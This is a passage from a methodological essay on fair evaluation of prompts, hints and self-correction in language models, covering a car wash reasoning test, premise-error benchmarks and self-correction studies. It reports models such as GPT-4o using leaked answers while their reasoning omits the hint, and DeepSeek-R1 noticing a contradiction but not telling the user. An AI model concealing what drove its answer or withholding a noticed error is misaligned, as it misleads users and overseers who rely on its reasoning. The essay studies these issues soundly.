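One variant of the prompt replaced the answer words with random first names, so the model had to learn that, say, "Anna" meant "yes". On MNLI, this prompt was still worth about 3,350 training examples, nearly as much as the original. On RTE, a much smaller task of the same kind, the prompt lost all its value. Evidently, the same prompt can help for different reasons depending on how much other data the model has to learn from.

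Measuring an instruction's value in examples sounds more concrete than measuring it in bits, but is just as ambiguous. Examples can also trigger an ability rather than teach it, as Reynolds and McDonell argued about translation. Moreover, the measure applies to a model in training, whereas people who use chat assistants prompt a model that is already trained.

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI agents on long tasks such as hacking and measured an expert's help in bits. When an agent never got through some stage alone, the model proposed several possible next actions. The software removed duplicates and sorted the rest by probability, and an expert picked the first action that seemed likely to make progress. Picking the action at position *i* counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help, which is 1 bit for the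 first, 2.6 for the second and 6.8 for the tenth. If the total is *b* bits, the estimated probability that the agent would have succeeded alone is 2^−*b*.

This is a clever way to limit what the expert can supply, since they can only choose among actions that the model proposed. But the conversion into a probability doesn't work. Accepting even the model's top-ranked action counts as 1 bit, so ten steps that the agent would always have got right add up to 10 bits, and the estimate falls to 1 in 1,024. Two experts may also disagree about which action looks promising and arrive at different totals for the same agent.

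### Jo's car wash experiment

Jo added different kinds of content to the prompt separately, which makes this a good experiment to audit. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question, with a distance of 100 metres, 20 times under each of six conditions. After a wrong or unclear answer, Jo followed up with "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?"

| System prompt | Chose "drive" at first | Corrected itself after the follow-up |
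|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 (0%) | 95% |
| Role | 0 of 20 (0%) | 100% |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 (30%) | 100% |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 (85%) | 67% |
| Role, STAR and facts | 19 of 20 (95%) | 0 of 1 |
| Role, STAR, facts and retrieved background | 20 of 20 (100%) | No errors to correct |

The role was an expert adviser. STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result) is a scheme that job candidates use to structure interview answers. The prompt told the model to state the situation, what needed to be accomplished, what action would achieve it and what the outcome would be. The facts were that the user, Sarah, was at home and had a 2022 Honda Civic in the driveway. The retrieved background included a road trip that had left the car dirty.

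The difference between 85% with STAR and 30% with the facts is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.001). Jo also credits the facts with 10 further points on top of STAR and the retrieved background with the last 5, but these gains are only two runs and one run. Two equally good prompts would differ by as much as the combined gain, from 17 correct runs to 20, about 23% of the time. The gain in bits can't be calculated directly because the bare condition had no correct runs. If its true rate was 14%, about the highest that 20 straight failures allow, STAR was worth 2.6 bits and the facts 1.1, and both were worth more if the true rate was lower.

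The facts are close to a question-specific hint, because they place the car in the driveway rather than at the car wash. STAR, a general procedure, contains less of the solution but helped much more. So the order of the table at the start of this section roughly indicates how much a prompt supplies, but it is a poor predictor of how much the prompt will raise the score.

Jo claims that STAR "does not give the model new information" and only makes it write down what it already has. This is right in Shannon's sense of information, since nothing in STAR is about cars. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the general point that processing a model's input creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. STAR did add a good deal of usable information.

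The question mentions a goal and a distance, and the model was ignoring the goal. The instruction to state "what needs to be accomplished" also directed the model to that goal. Four equally orderly steps about time, cost, weather and exercise might have left the score at zero. Jo didn't test matched control text of this kind, so the experiment can't separate the effect of naming the goal from the effect of having any structure.

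The response times are some evidence that STAR doesn't work simply by making the model write more. With the role alone, the median response took 7.6 seconds, against 4.6 with no system prompt, and every answer was still wrong. With STAR it took 7.9 seconds. Time is only a rough measure of length, but these times suggest that the model wrote about as much with the role alone as with STAR, even though the results were very different. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* prints the full STAR prompt, in which the role comes with advice to "consider all relevant factors". If the role-only prompt had the same line, as seems likely, then a general instruction to be thorough produced no correct answers here.

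Jo's explanation is that the task statement determines the answer. In all 17 correct runs with STAR, the model wrote a task about the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three wrong runs, it wrote a task about the person. This fits the explanation, but a model that was already likely to answer that the person should drive might also be more likely to write about the car. Giving the model a task statement, about the car in some runs and about the person in others, would test the explanation properly.

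In the bare condition, the model corrected nearly all of its wrong answers after the follow-up question, so it clearly could use the fact that a car has to be present. But the follow-up is a very strong hint, and Jo concedes that it is leading. The model corrected itself less often after using STAR. Jo finds this paradoxical and suggests that a structured argument is harder to abandon. That may be so, but the evidence is only four wrong answers, two of which the model corrected.

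Jo's experiment tested one model on one question, with no version of the question that lacked the constraint. Li and colleagues compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where the customer can leave the car at home. Without such a comparison, neither Jo's experiment nor Opper's can rule out that the model simply became more likely to recommend driving in general, though there is no particular reason to think that STAR had this effect.

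*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the follow-up study, doesn't show that STAR helps Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model chose "drive" in 100 of 100 runs with STAR, but the study includes no runs of that model without it, so the newer model might have done as well with no help. The more interesting result is that STAR failed inside the long system prompt of an interview-coaching product, even though that version of the Task step asked for "the goal or constraint", a stronger hint than the original gave. Jo argues that instructions to lead with specifics and keep most answers to 30–60 words push the model to answer before it reasons. In one test the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", then went through the four steps, stated that the car had to be there and ended by recommending the drive. The explanation is plausible, but Jo didn't remove the style instructions to see whether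 the score recovered.

### Finding errors when told to look

The same questions arise on a much larger scale in Premise Critique Bench, a benchmark of flawed mathematics problems. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) planted an error in each of 1,200 sound problems. In one problem, 10% of a library's books are in German, but a few words later the figure is 20%. Others contain a false inference or a worked solution with a mistake. Each problem has three versions: the original, the flawed one, and the flawed one with an added instruction. The instruction was "Check if there are any errors in the question's premises before answering", followed by a request to report any the model found.

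OpenAI's o3-mini judged the answers, and a model succeeded if its answer identified the error and explained it. The table gives the results for five of the 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The last column converts each pair of averages into bits.

| Model | Reported the error unprompted | Reported it when instructed | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% | 2.4 |
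| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% | 0.8 |

Li, Li and colleagues conclude that many models have the underlying ability to criticise premises but don't use it unless told to. This conclusion has some merit, because the instruction doesn't reveal where the error is, and a model can't pick out a specific contradiction just by being cautious. Extra computation also probably doesn't explain the instruction's effect on most of the reasoning models. On the easier problems, o4-mini's average output fell from 782 tokens to 664 with the instruction, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 2,590 to 1,014. Seven of the eight reasoning models wrote less with the instruction than without it.

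But the instruction also makes an error seem likely. Most mathematics problems given to a model are sound, so it is usually right to treat an odd sentence as a slip and carry on. Once the prompt mentions errors, the same sentence looks like what the user is asking about. On this reading, the model does better because the prompt has raised its estimate of how often problems are flawed, and it might not recognize when to check for errors without the instruction.

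The request to report errors also gives the model a missing task requirement, which is that the user wants to hear about them. In one problem, a girl uses a quarter of a skein of yarn, but the amount is given as 182 yards, which is half of a 364-yard skein. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 noticed the contradiction and went back over it several times. It then decided to ignore the quarter and answered the user without mentioning the contradiction. Li, Li and colleagues think that o3-mini and o4-mini often did the same. If so, o4-mini's 4.0% is the rate at which it told users about errors, and it may have noticed many more. Part of its large gain would then come from being given the missing requirement. Asking the model only to mention any error it happened to notice would show how large that part is.

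To tell whether an instruction reveals latent ability or only makes the model more suspicious of errors, a tester needs to know how often the model objects to sound problems. Li, Li and colleagues never gave the instruction with the sound problems, which they used only as a baseline for answer length, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. The scoring makes this omission worse, because an answer passes if it contains at least one valid criticism, even if it also lists five imaginary errors.

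False alarms could outnumber real discoveries. Suppose 5% of the problems that students submit are flawed, and the instructed model catches 74% of these but also objects to 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 problems, it would correctly report 37 errors and raise 190 false alarms, so about five in six of its objections would be wrong. The 20% is invented, and the true rate may be close to zero, which would be strong evidence of latent ability. Running the instruction on the 1,200 sound problems would have measured this rate.

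### Hints that the model doesn't mention

It is tempting to find out whether a hint produced an answer by reading the model's reasoning, but models often use hints without mentioning them. Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash problems with the answer attached. Some prompts attributed the answer to a professor. Others presented it as restricted data that a research assistant had forgotten to delete. On 100 problems from AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians, GPT-4o got the following results:

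| Prompt | Correct answers | Reasoning mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 17.5% | – |
| Professor gives the answer | 47.9% | 4.2% |
| Professor gives a sum that equals the answer | 25.5% | 14.3% |
| "Restricted data" gives the answer | 70.8% | 3.1% |

The percentages cover only the responses in the required format, which were at least 96% of the total here. With the leaked answer, GPT-4o's score quadrupled, but its reasoning almost never mentioned where the answer came from. Someone who read only the reasoning would conclude that the model had become much better at competition mathematics. Readers are most likely to miss the hints that reveal the most. Gemini 2.0 Flash mentioned the hint in about 78% of its AIME responses when the hint was an arithmetic expression it had to evaluate, and in none when the professor stated the answer outright.

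The leaked answer was worth 2.0 bits to GPT-4o, while the instruction to check for errors, which contained no answers, was worth 4.2 bits to o4-mini. The models and problems differ, but a large number of bits does not mean a prompt contained much of the solution.

Giving a model a wrong hint reveals more than reading its written reasoning. On GSM-Hard, a set of school math problems with awkward numbers, GPT-4o scored 67.7% without a hint and 40.0% when the hint, a professor's expression, led to a wrong answer. A model that worked out the answers independently would not have lost those points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly uses hints toward an answer other than the model's first one, and counts only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. The paper also argues that a model's silence about a hint doesn't prove its reasoning is unfaithful.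 A model can leave out a hint and still describe the rest of its reasoning accurately, and it can mention a hint that had no effect on it.

Reasoning models may acknowledge using hints more often than GPT-4o does. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which the reasoning of three such models was substantially more faithful than that of ordinary models, though the study used only one kind of hint. Testers still can't rely on this, so it is safer to assume that a model may have used any hint in its prompt, whether or not its reasoning mentions the hint.

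### When a harmless instruction lowers the score

Some instructions give the model no new information but still make its results worse. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had solved and extracted five features of its successful answer, such as the length, a keyword or the method. They then gave the model the same problem with those features as requirements. The model had already met all of these requirements without being told to, so adding them should have made no difference.

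Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of the problems it had solved before, averaged over mathematics, questions that combine several facts, and programming. Most other models did worse. GLM-Z1-32B, a smaller open model, solved only 38.2% of the programming problems it had solved before. In another test, models included the required keywords more than 94% of the time but solved only 84% of the problems, so following the instructions interfered with solving the problems.

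The true effect is probably smaller than these figures. Qi and colleagues tested only problems that the model had already solved, so rewording could lower the score but never raise it, even if it would have helped the model solve other problems. Their control supports this. When they paraphrased the mathematics problems to the same length without adding requirements, six models still lost 5.4 points on average, compared with 10.6 when they added requirements. Qi and colleagues call the loss from paraphrasing negligible, but it is about half of the total.

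The requirements themselves seem to account for the remaining drop of roughly 5 points. Telling the models to put the correct solution first barely helped, and telling them to think before answering made performance slightly worse on average, mostly because GLM-Z1-32B dropped 12 points. A self-checking prompt could similarly hurt a model that already checks its work.

In the theory of usable information, Xu and colleagues assume that the observer can ignore an extra input, so the input can never hurt on average. Language models, however, don't reliably ignore what is in their prompts. The measured gain is therefore the help from an instruction's content minus the harm from having one more instruction to follow. An instruction that leaves the score unchanged may have supplied nothing, or it may have supplied a useful hint and done an equal amount of harm.

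## Comparing self-checking with a fair baseline

A tester can let the model answer first and then ask it to check, instead of adding an instruction to the question. Suppose the tester asks, "My bike has a flat tyre. The repair shop is ten minutes away by bike or half an hour on foot. Should I cycle or walk?" The model answers "cycle". The tester replies, "Review your answer and correct any mistakes", and the model changes its answer to "walk". If the model corrects enough answers this way, its score rises, but that alone does not show that it can find its own mistakes.

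In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer without any outside information about whether its first answer was right. In 2023 several research groups reported large gains from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated some of these experiments and traced the gains to use of the answer key, a vague first prompt or extra computation. The models they tested are long out of date, but testers can still make all of these mistakes.

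### When the answer key decides what to revise

In the experiments, the model answered a question, received the message "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then answered again in light of the problems it had found. The earlier researchers had also used a stopping rule, under which software compared each answer with the correct one and ended the process once they matched. This is oracle feedback, which depends on knowing the correct answer. The rule never reveals that answer to the model, but it prevents the model from changing an answer that is already correct. It also means that the model is asked to "find problems" only when its answer is wrong, so there is always a problem to find.

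Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the stopping rule. The table shows the results on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question.

| Procedure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 75.8% | 82.0% |
| Up to two revisions, stopping when correct | 89.7% | 85.5% |
| Up to two random guesses, stopping when correct | 87.9% | 91.0% |
| One revision, no stopping rule | 38.1% | 79.5% |
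| Two revisions, no stopping rule | 41.8% | 80.0% |

The guessing scores come from arithmetic alone. GPT-3.5 gets 24.2% of the questions wrong at first. For each of these, four options remain, so a random guess is right 1/4 of the time. If it is wrong, three options remain, and the next guess is right 1/3 of the time. The expected score after two guesses is therefore:

75.8 + 24.2 × (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3) = 75.8 + 24.2 × 1/2 = 87.9

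This matches the figure Huang and colleagues give. After four guesses, the score would be 100%. With the stopping rule, GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its errors by reviewing its answers. Guessing would have corrected 50%, so almost all of GPT-3.5's gain could have come from the stopping rule. GPT-4 corrected only 19% of its errors, probably because it often repeated its first answer.

Guessing does not help on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because the answer can be any number. GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the stopping rule and fell to 74.7% without it. A fair baseline for the 84.3% would give the model the same number of fresh attempts under the same stopping rule, without having it review its answers between attempts.

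The wording of the message may explain much of the fall to 38.1%, so the fall alone doesn't prove that the model can't judge its own answers. About three quarters of GPT-3.5's answers were right, and it was told to find problems with those too. On CommonSenseQA the wrong options are usually related to the question, so a model told to find a problem can easily pick another option that looks plausible. GPT-3.5 also replaced a right answer with a wrong one in a mathematics problem about a man who eats two yogurts a day, which cost $5 for four. It correctly worked out that he spends $75 in 30 days. When asked to find problems, it called this a mistake and changed the answer to $37.50.

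Huang and colleagues tried other prompt wordings on the mathematics problems, and none improved the results. GPT-4's accuracy on these problems also fell, from 95.5% to 89.0% after two revisions. So the negative result for these models doesn't depend on one bad prompt, though the size of the fall on CommonSenseQA probably does.

Oracle feedback is legitimate when the user will have it too. A programmer can run tests on a model's code and send back the error messages, so a score that relies on such tests reflects results the programmer can get. Someone asking for help with a flat tyre has no answer key to check the model's advice against, so a score that relies on one doesn't reflect the help that person would get.

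*More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) gave models even more help. It tested small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. When a model got a question wrong, it received its own reasoning and the correct answer, and had to write itself a hint that didn't reveal the answer before trying again with that hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, and gains tended to be smaller when hints were longer.

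Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model which can't explain its error when given the right answer is unlikely to find the error without it. The argument is sensible for models of this size, although writing a useful hint is a somewhat different skill from noticing a mistake. Even the 4.4-point gain may overstate how much the hints helped. Only the wrong answers got a second attempt, so the score couldn't fall, and some of those attempts would have succeeded by luck without a hint.

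### Requirements missing from the first prompt

A checking prompt often explains the task better than the original prompt. In the CommonGen-Hard task, a model has to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and its score is the share of concepts it includes. The original prompt never made clear that all of them were required, but the checking stage made this clear by having the model identify the missing concepts and add them.

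Huang and colleagues repeated this experiment with GPT-3.5, which scored 53.0% at first and 61.1% after self-correction. They then added one sentence to the first prompt: "Write a reasonable paragraph that includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts". With this prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. Stating the requirement at the start raised the first-attempt score by 28.8 points, more than three times the gain from self-correction with the original prompt, without extra calls to the model.

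If the checking message for the flat tyre is "Make sure that the plan works with the bike in its current state", the baseline's first prompt should include the same sentence, because it is a strong hint in either place. Some checking instructions only make sense once there is an answer to check, but the first prompt can still ask the model to draft an answer, check each step and then give a final version.

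### More answers from the same model

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. This may catch errors, but it also produces many more answers than a single attempt, so it should be compared with another method that uses many answers. One such method is majority voting, also known as self-consistency, in which the model answers the question several times independently and the most common answer is chosen. On the school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that debate scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%. A single answer from GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% in their main experiment, so comparing debate only with a single answer would hide the fact that the copies do better without communicating.

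Majority voting is a strong baseline in mathematics because wrong answers tend to differ from each other while right ones agree. It can be a very weak baseline on questions with a misleading cue. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of correctly choosing "walk" each time it answers the flat tyre question. The majority of nine independent answers will then be right 73% of the time. If the chance is 40%, the majority will be right only 27% of the time, because voting amplifies the model's more likely answer. Comparing self-checking only with voting on such questions will therefore make self-checking look better than it is.

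### Rules for a fair comparison

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research on self-correction up to May 2024. It concluded that no major work had shown, under fair conditions, a model successfully correcting itself in general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to generate. The exception was tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each name separately.

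Many of the reviewed experiments gave the model a worse prompt for its first answer than for checking that answer. One method included examples with wrong labels in the first prompt but correct instructions in the checking prompt. Others did not ask models to avoid harmful content in their first answers, then measured how well the models removed it.

Kamoi and colleagues' remedy is to start from the best possible first answer, produced with all the information available at the checking stage. If the model can use a search engine to check its answer, it should also be able to search before answering. But they consider it fair to use a program that runs code only for checking, because there is nothing to run until the model has written some code.

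What else a fair experiment needs depends on the question it is meant to answer:

| Question | First answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model improve its answer by itself? | The best possible, with the same model and information as the check | Final answer against first answer |
| Can it improve its answer with outside help, such as a search engine? | The best possible, using the same help wherever it is useful | Final answer against first answer |
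| Does the whole procedure beat other methods? | Any | Final answer against strong alternatives at a similar computing cost |

None of these questions allows feedback from an answer key. Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring the feedback itself, for example by counting how many errors the model detects, because they found that models could usually correct an answer when given reliable feedback about what was wrong. Researchers who report that self-correction fails also have obligations, such as using a strong checking prompt. Huang and colleagues asked the model to "find problems" in answers that were mostly right, which isn't clearly a strong prompt.

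However, these rules require equal computation only when self-checking is compared with other methods. An experiment testing whether a model can improve its answer by itself can follow every rule for that question and still not show whether the model found a mistake or just benefited from a second try. To credit the gain to checking, researchers have to match the computation in that experiment too.

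### A blind spot for a model's own errors

There is some evidence that models can correct errors when a prompt gives them no facts about the question. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, took questions with wrong answers, some as simple as "1 + 1 = 3", and put the wrong answer in one of two places. It appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, as if the model had written it. The model then carried on from there. If a model corrects the user's error but not the same error in its own reply, it must have the knowledge it needs. Tsui measures the difference as follows:

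blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own reply) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

One of Tsui's three tests contained 1,313 school mathematics problems, each with an error in its solution. On average, 14 models without step-by-step reasoning reached the right answer 88.1% of the time when the error was the user's and 18.3% of the time when it was their own. These averages give a blind spot of 1 − 0.183/0.881, or 79%. Across all three tests, the blind spot averaged 64.5%.

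Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply. The success rate on the mathematics problems rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, and across the tests the blind spot shrank by 89.3%. "But" and "However" raised the success rate on the same problems to about 60%. "Wait" gives no information about the problem, and suspicion alone can't produce a specific number, so the improvement is good evidence of latent ability, at least for the errors that Tsui inserted.

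It is less clear how much of the effect comes from extra computation. Tsui limited every reply to 1,024 tokens, but replies could still differ in length. In one of Tsui's examples, the model ends its reply immediately after "The answer is 3", whereas adding "Wait" would have forced it to continue. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens on the hardest test made little difference, so the models had enough tokens, but they may still have needed an added word to make them continue. All three added words suggest that a correction is coming, and testing a neutral word such as "Also" would show whether that suggestion matters.

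The tests also contained only wrong answers, so reconsidering was always right. They therefore can't measure how many correct answers a model would abandon after "Wait". In the easiest test, about half of the 286 questions ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and a model can get those right just by switching its answer.

Tsui also tested small models on errors they had made themselves. When Tsui presented these errors as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch, since it could have failed on the rest for reasons other than missing knowledge. The low figures also suggest that inserted errors are easier to correct than a model's own, which are concentrated in problems that are hard for it. An inserted error can appear in a problem that the model would have solved.

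Models trained to reason step by step had little or no blind spot, and several of them often began their continuation with "Wait" unprompted. Adding "Wait" to DeepSeek-V3's replies raised its average success rate from 56.7% to 90.2%, about the same as the 90.8% its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, achieved without it. Such a prompt will therefore probably help a current reasoning model less, because the model may already check its own work.

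### Problems that are easy to check

The best recent evidence for self-correction comes from problems whose answers a model can check mechanically. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models 234 satisfiability problems. Each problem is a list of clauses such as "x1 or x15 or not x19", and the model must set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding a solution can take a long search, but checking one only requires going through the list.

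Every model improved. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 60.7% to 82.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. The next table breaks down the changes in answers on these problems and on two multiple-choice tests. Each cell gives the percentage of all questions on which a wrong answer became right, followed by the percentage on which a right answer became wrong.

| Model | Satisfiability | BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) |
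|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 12.8 / 13.3 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 7.0 / 3.3 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 15.5 / 9.8 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

On the satisfiability problems, the models corrected many wrong answers and spoiled almost no right ones. Mistral Large, for example, corrected 76 and spoiled 5. Random changes would not produce this pattern, so the models must have been able to tell good solutions from bad ones.

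On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, which Stav and colleagues count as a significant improvement. But it also changed nearly two thirds of its correct answers to wrong ones, losing 8.5 of the original 13.5 points. Random guessing among five options would score 20%. When a model starts below chance, changing its answers at random is enough to raise its score, so this gain is weak evidence that the model found any mistakes.

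Stav and colleagues checked that their revision prompts contained no new information about the task, but the prompts weren't equally helpful. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the first prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine" or a "precise multiple-choice answering engine", while the final one included the sentence "You may think step by step". This difference could account for much of the improvement on the benchmark's open-ended questions, where DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 35.3% to 47.0%. On the satisfiability problems, only the checking prompt included an instruction to go through the clauses one by one. A fair baseline would include that instruction in the first prompt too.

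The experiment didn't give the first answer and self-correction equal computation either. Each model gave its first answer at a temperature of zero, and self-correction then took one or two more calls. Stav and colleagues leave comparisons with majority voting and other uses of the extra calls to future work. Their results therefore show that self-correction can improve on a first answer, but not that it is the best use of the extra calls.

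The way Stav and colleagues presented the first answer may also have helped. They called it a "proposed solution", and in two word games they attributed it to "another player", whereas Huang and colleagues asked the model to review "your previous answer". Tsui found that models correct other people's errors more readily than their own, so the wording could be one reason the two teams got such different results, along with newer models and more easily checked problems.

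Self-correction lowered scores on some tasks. In Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue 98.7% of the time and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a sign that something is wrong with the prompt or the task. They also had two models rate the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard by how easy it is to verify an answer. Tasks rated easier to verify tended to gain more from self-correction (a rank correlation of 0.65). Self-correction raised scores by 13.4 points on logic puzzles about who is lying and lowered them by 4.3 points on film recommendations.

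A satisfiability problem lists every condition that the answer must meet. The flat tyre question does not include the condition that the bike must be fit to ride, so a model can check every condition in the question and still recommend cycling. The gains on satisfiability problems provide good evidence that models can check stated conditions, but little evidence about whether they can find unstated ones.

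### The Mathematical Olympiad pipeline

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for school students, with six problems that require full proofs. In July 2025, days after that year's problems became public, Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved five of them in a loop of repeated checking. The loop works as follows:

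1. The model writes a number of solutions. The prompt demands a rigorous justification for every step and counts a correct answer with flawed reasoning as a failure.
2. The model reviews and improves each solution. Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens of thinking per call and almost always ran out on the first attempt, so this step also gives it room to continue.
3. The same model, now with a prompt that makes it act as a verifier, goes through the solution step by step. It lists critical errors and gaps in the justification but must not repair them.
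4. The model reviews this list, in order to remove mistaken complaints.
5. The model rewrites the solution and returns it to the verifier.
6. The loop accepts a solution if it passes the verifier five times, and rejects it if serious problems keep coming back.

No step in this loop requires knowing the solution, so the design avoids oracle feedback. It also avoids withholding requirements, because the first prompt already states the standard of rigour that the verifier applies. But in the first experiments, Huang and Yang added a sentence to two problems. For Problem 1, about covering points with lines, they wrote "Let us try to solve the problem by induction." For Problem 2, about two intersecting circles, they suggested analytic geometry.

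Huang and Yang acknowledged that these sentences were hints, but argued that the hints mainly saved computation, because induction and analytic geometry are standard methods and a system with many agents would have assigned an agent to each anyway. This is reasonable, but a person still chose a suitable method for each problem, and choosing a method is part of solving an Olympiad problem.

Huang and Yang later tested the argument by removing the hints and changing nothing else. Gemini 2.5 Pro still solved both problems but used more compute. Grok-4 and GPT-5 also solved the same five problems in the loop without hints. This settles the best-case claim, since the models could find the methods themselves, but hints can still be useful. Suppose a hint raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1 in 40 to 1 in 5. The expected number of attempts then falls from 40 to 5, a gain of 3 bits.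 In a test limited to ten attempts, that hint would make a large difference. Huang and Yang don't report how much more compute the runs without hints used, so we can't calculate the gain from their hints.

Huang and Yang compare their results with those of MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions. MathArena let each model write 32 solutions and selected the best. GPT-5 scored highest, at 38.1%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 31.6% and Grok-4 at 21.4%. Huang and Yang put their own score at about 85.7%, although five complete solutions out of six come to 83.3%. Either figure is more than twice GPT-5's score.

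This is a much stronger baseline than a single attempt, but it may not match the loop's computation. For Problem 3 alone, Huang and Yang started from 20 solutions. If each of these went through the improvement step, the model had made 40 long calls before the first verification, so the loop probably used more computation than the 32 attempts. The extra computation may explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the loop can repair a flawed attempt, while selecting the best of 32 attempts can't produce a correct solution if all of them are flawed.

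MathArena also ran the published code on a 2025 competition for university students, held after the code was released. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% without it. Among the 434 human participants, those scores would have ranked 3rd and 92nd. Huang and Yang couldn't have adapted the loop to these problems, so its success didn't depend on hints for particular questions. However, the runs with and without the loop still used different amounts of computation.

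All three models failed on Problem 6. Gemini's attempted proof assumed that every tile in a grid had to lie entirely on one side of certain squares, which is false. Checking seems to have helped most when an attempt already had roughly the right approach. This fits Huang and Yang's description of their method, which samples many solutions in the hope that at least one overlaps with a correct one, and then improves it.

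### Building the baseline

A tester who wants to know whether self-checking helps with questions like the flat tyre one should first decide whether to claim that the model can find its own mistakes or that the procedure gives the best answers for the money. These claims need different comparisons, and the second can be true when the first is false.

The next step is to go through the checking message and copy everything it reveals about the task into the first prompt. This includes the required format, permission to reason step by step, and any request to mention problems. The tester can then run four conditions on the same questions:

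| Condition | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The question | None |
| Full instructions | The question, with everything the checking message reveals | None |
| Second attempt | The same as for full instructions | "Answer the question again and explain your answer." |
| Self-check | The same as for full instructions | "Check your answer for mistakes, then answer again." |

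Suppose the scores are 60%, 71%, 74% and 75%. Better instructions account for 11 points of the gain, a second attempt for 3, and the request to check for 1. Comparing only the first and last conditions would wrongly attribute all 15 points to self-checking. If the scores were 60%, 61%, 62% and 75%, the request to check would account for 13 of the 15 points, though the word "mistakes" might still have made the model more likely to change its answer.

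The second attempt should use about as many tokens as the self-check. The tester has to count every token, including any hidden reasoning, because token use can differ greatly even when the limits or numbers of calls are equal. If the self-check uses more, the tester can ask for a longer explanation in the second attempt or allow a third. A claim about the best use of money also needs a comparison with majority voting at the same cost. On questions with a misleading cue, the second attempt is usually harder to beat than majority voting.

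The tester must not use the answer key until the final scoring. It is easy to do so by accident, for example by rechecking only the wrong answers, reporting whichever round scored highest, or trying ten checking prompts on the test questions and keeping the best one. Huang and colleagues point out that searching for a checking prompt this way uses feedback from the answers, and that the same effort might have improved the first prompt just as much. The tester should therefore develop both prompts on a separate set of questions and spend equal effort on each.

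Finally, the tester should count the changes in both directions, as Stav and colleagues did, because the net gain doesn't show them. Suppose self-checking gains 10 questions out of 200. If it corrected 12 answers and spoiled 2, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a model equally likely to correct or spoil an answer would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1% of the time. If it corrected 30 and spoiled 20, the net gain is the same, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time. Users would also notice the difference, since in the second case the model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one on one question in ten.

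## Writing questions in pairs, with and without the constraint

Even with a fair baseline, a test can't show that a model infers unstated constraints if every question contains one. Suppose a user asks, "I want to get my dog washed at the pet shop next to my office. Should I go straight from work or go home first?" The user has to go home first because the dog is there. A model that always answers "go home first" would score 100% on questions like this without taking the dog into account, just as a model that always answers "drive" would on the car wash question.

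Models sometimes give the right answer for an irrelevant reason. Opper AI has published answers to the car wash question, and one recommends driving because it "eliminates the need to walk with a potentially wet car". A tester who checks only the choice would mark this answer correct.

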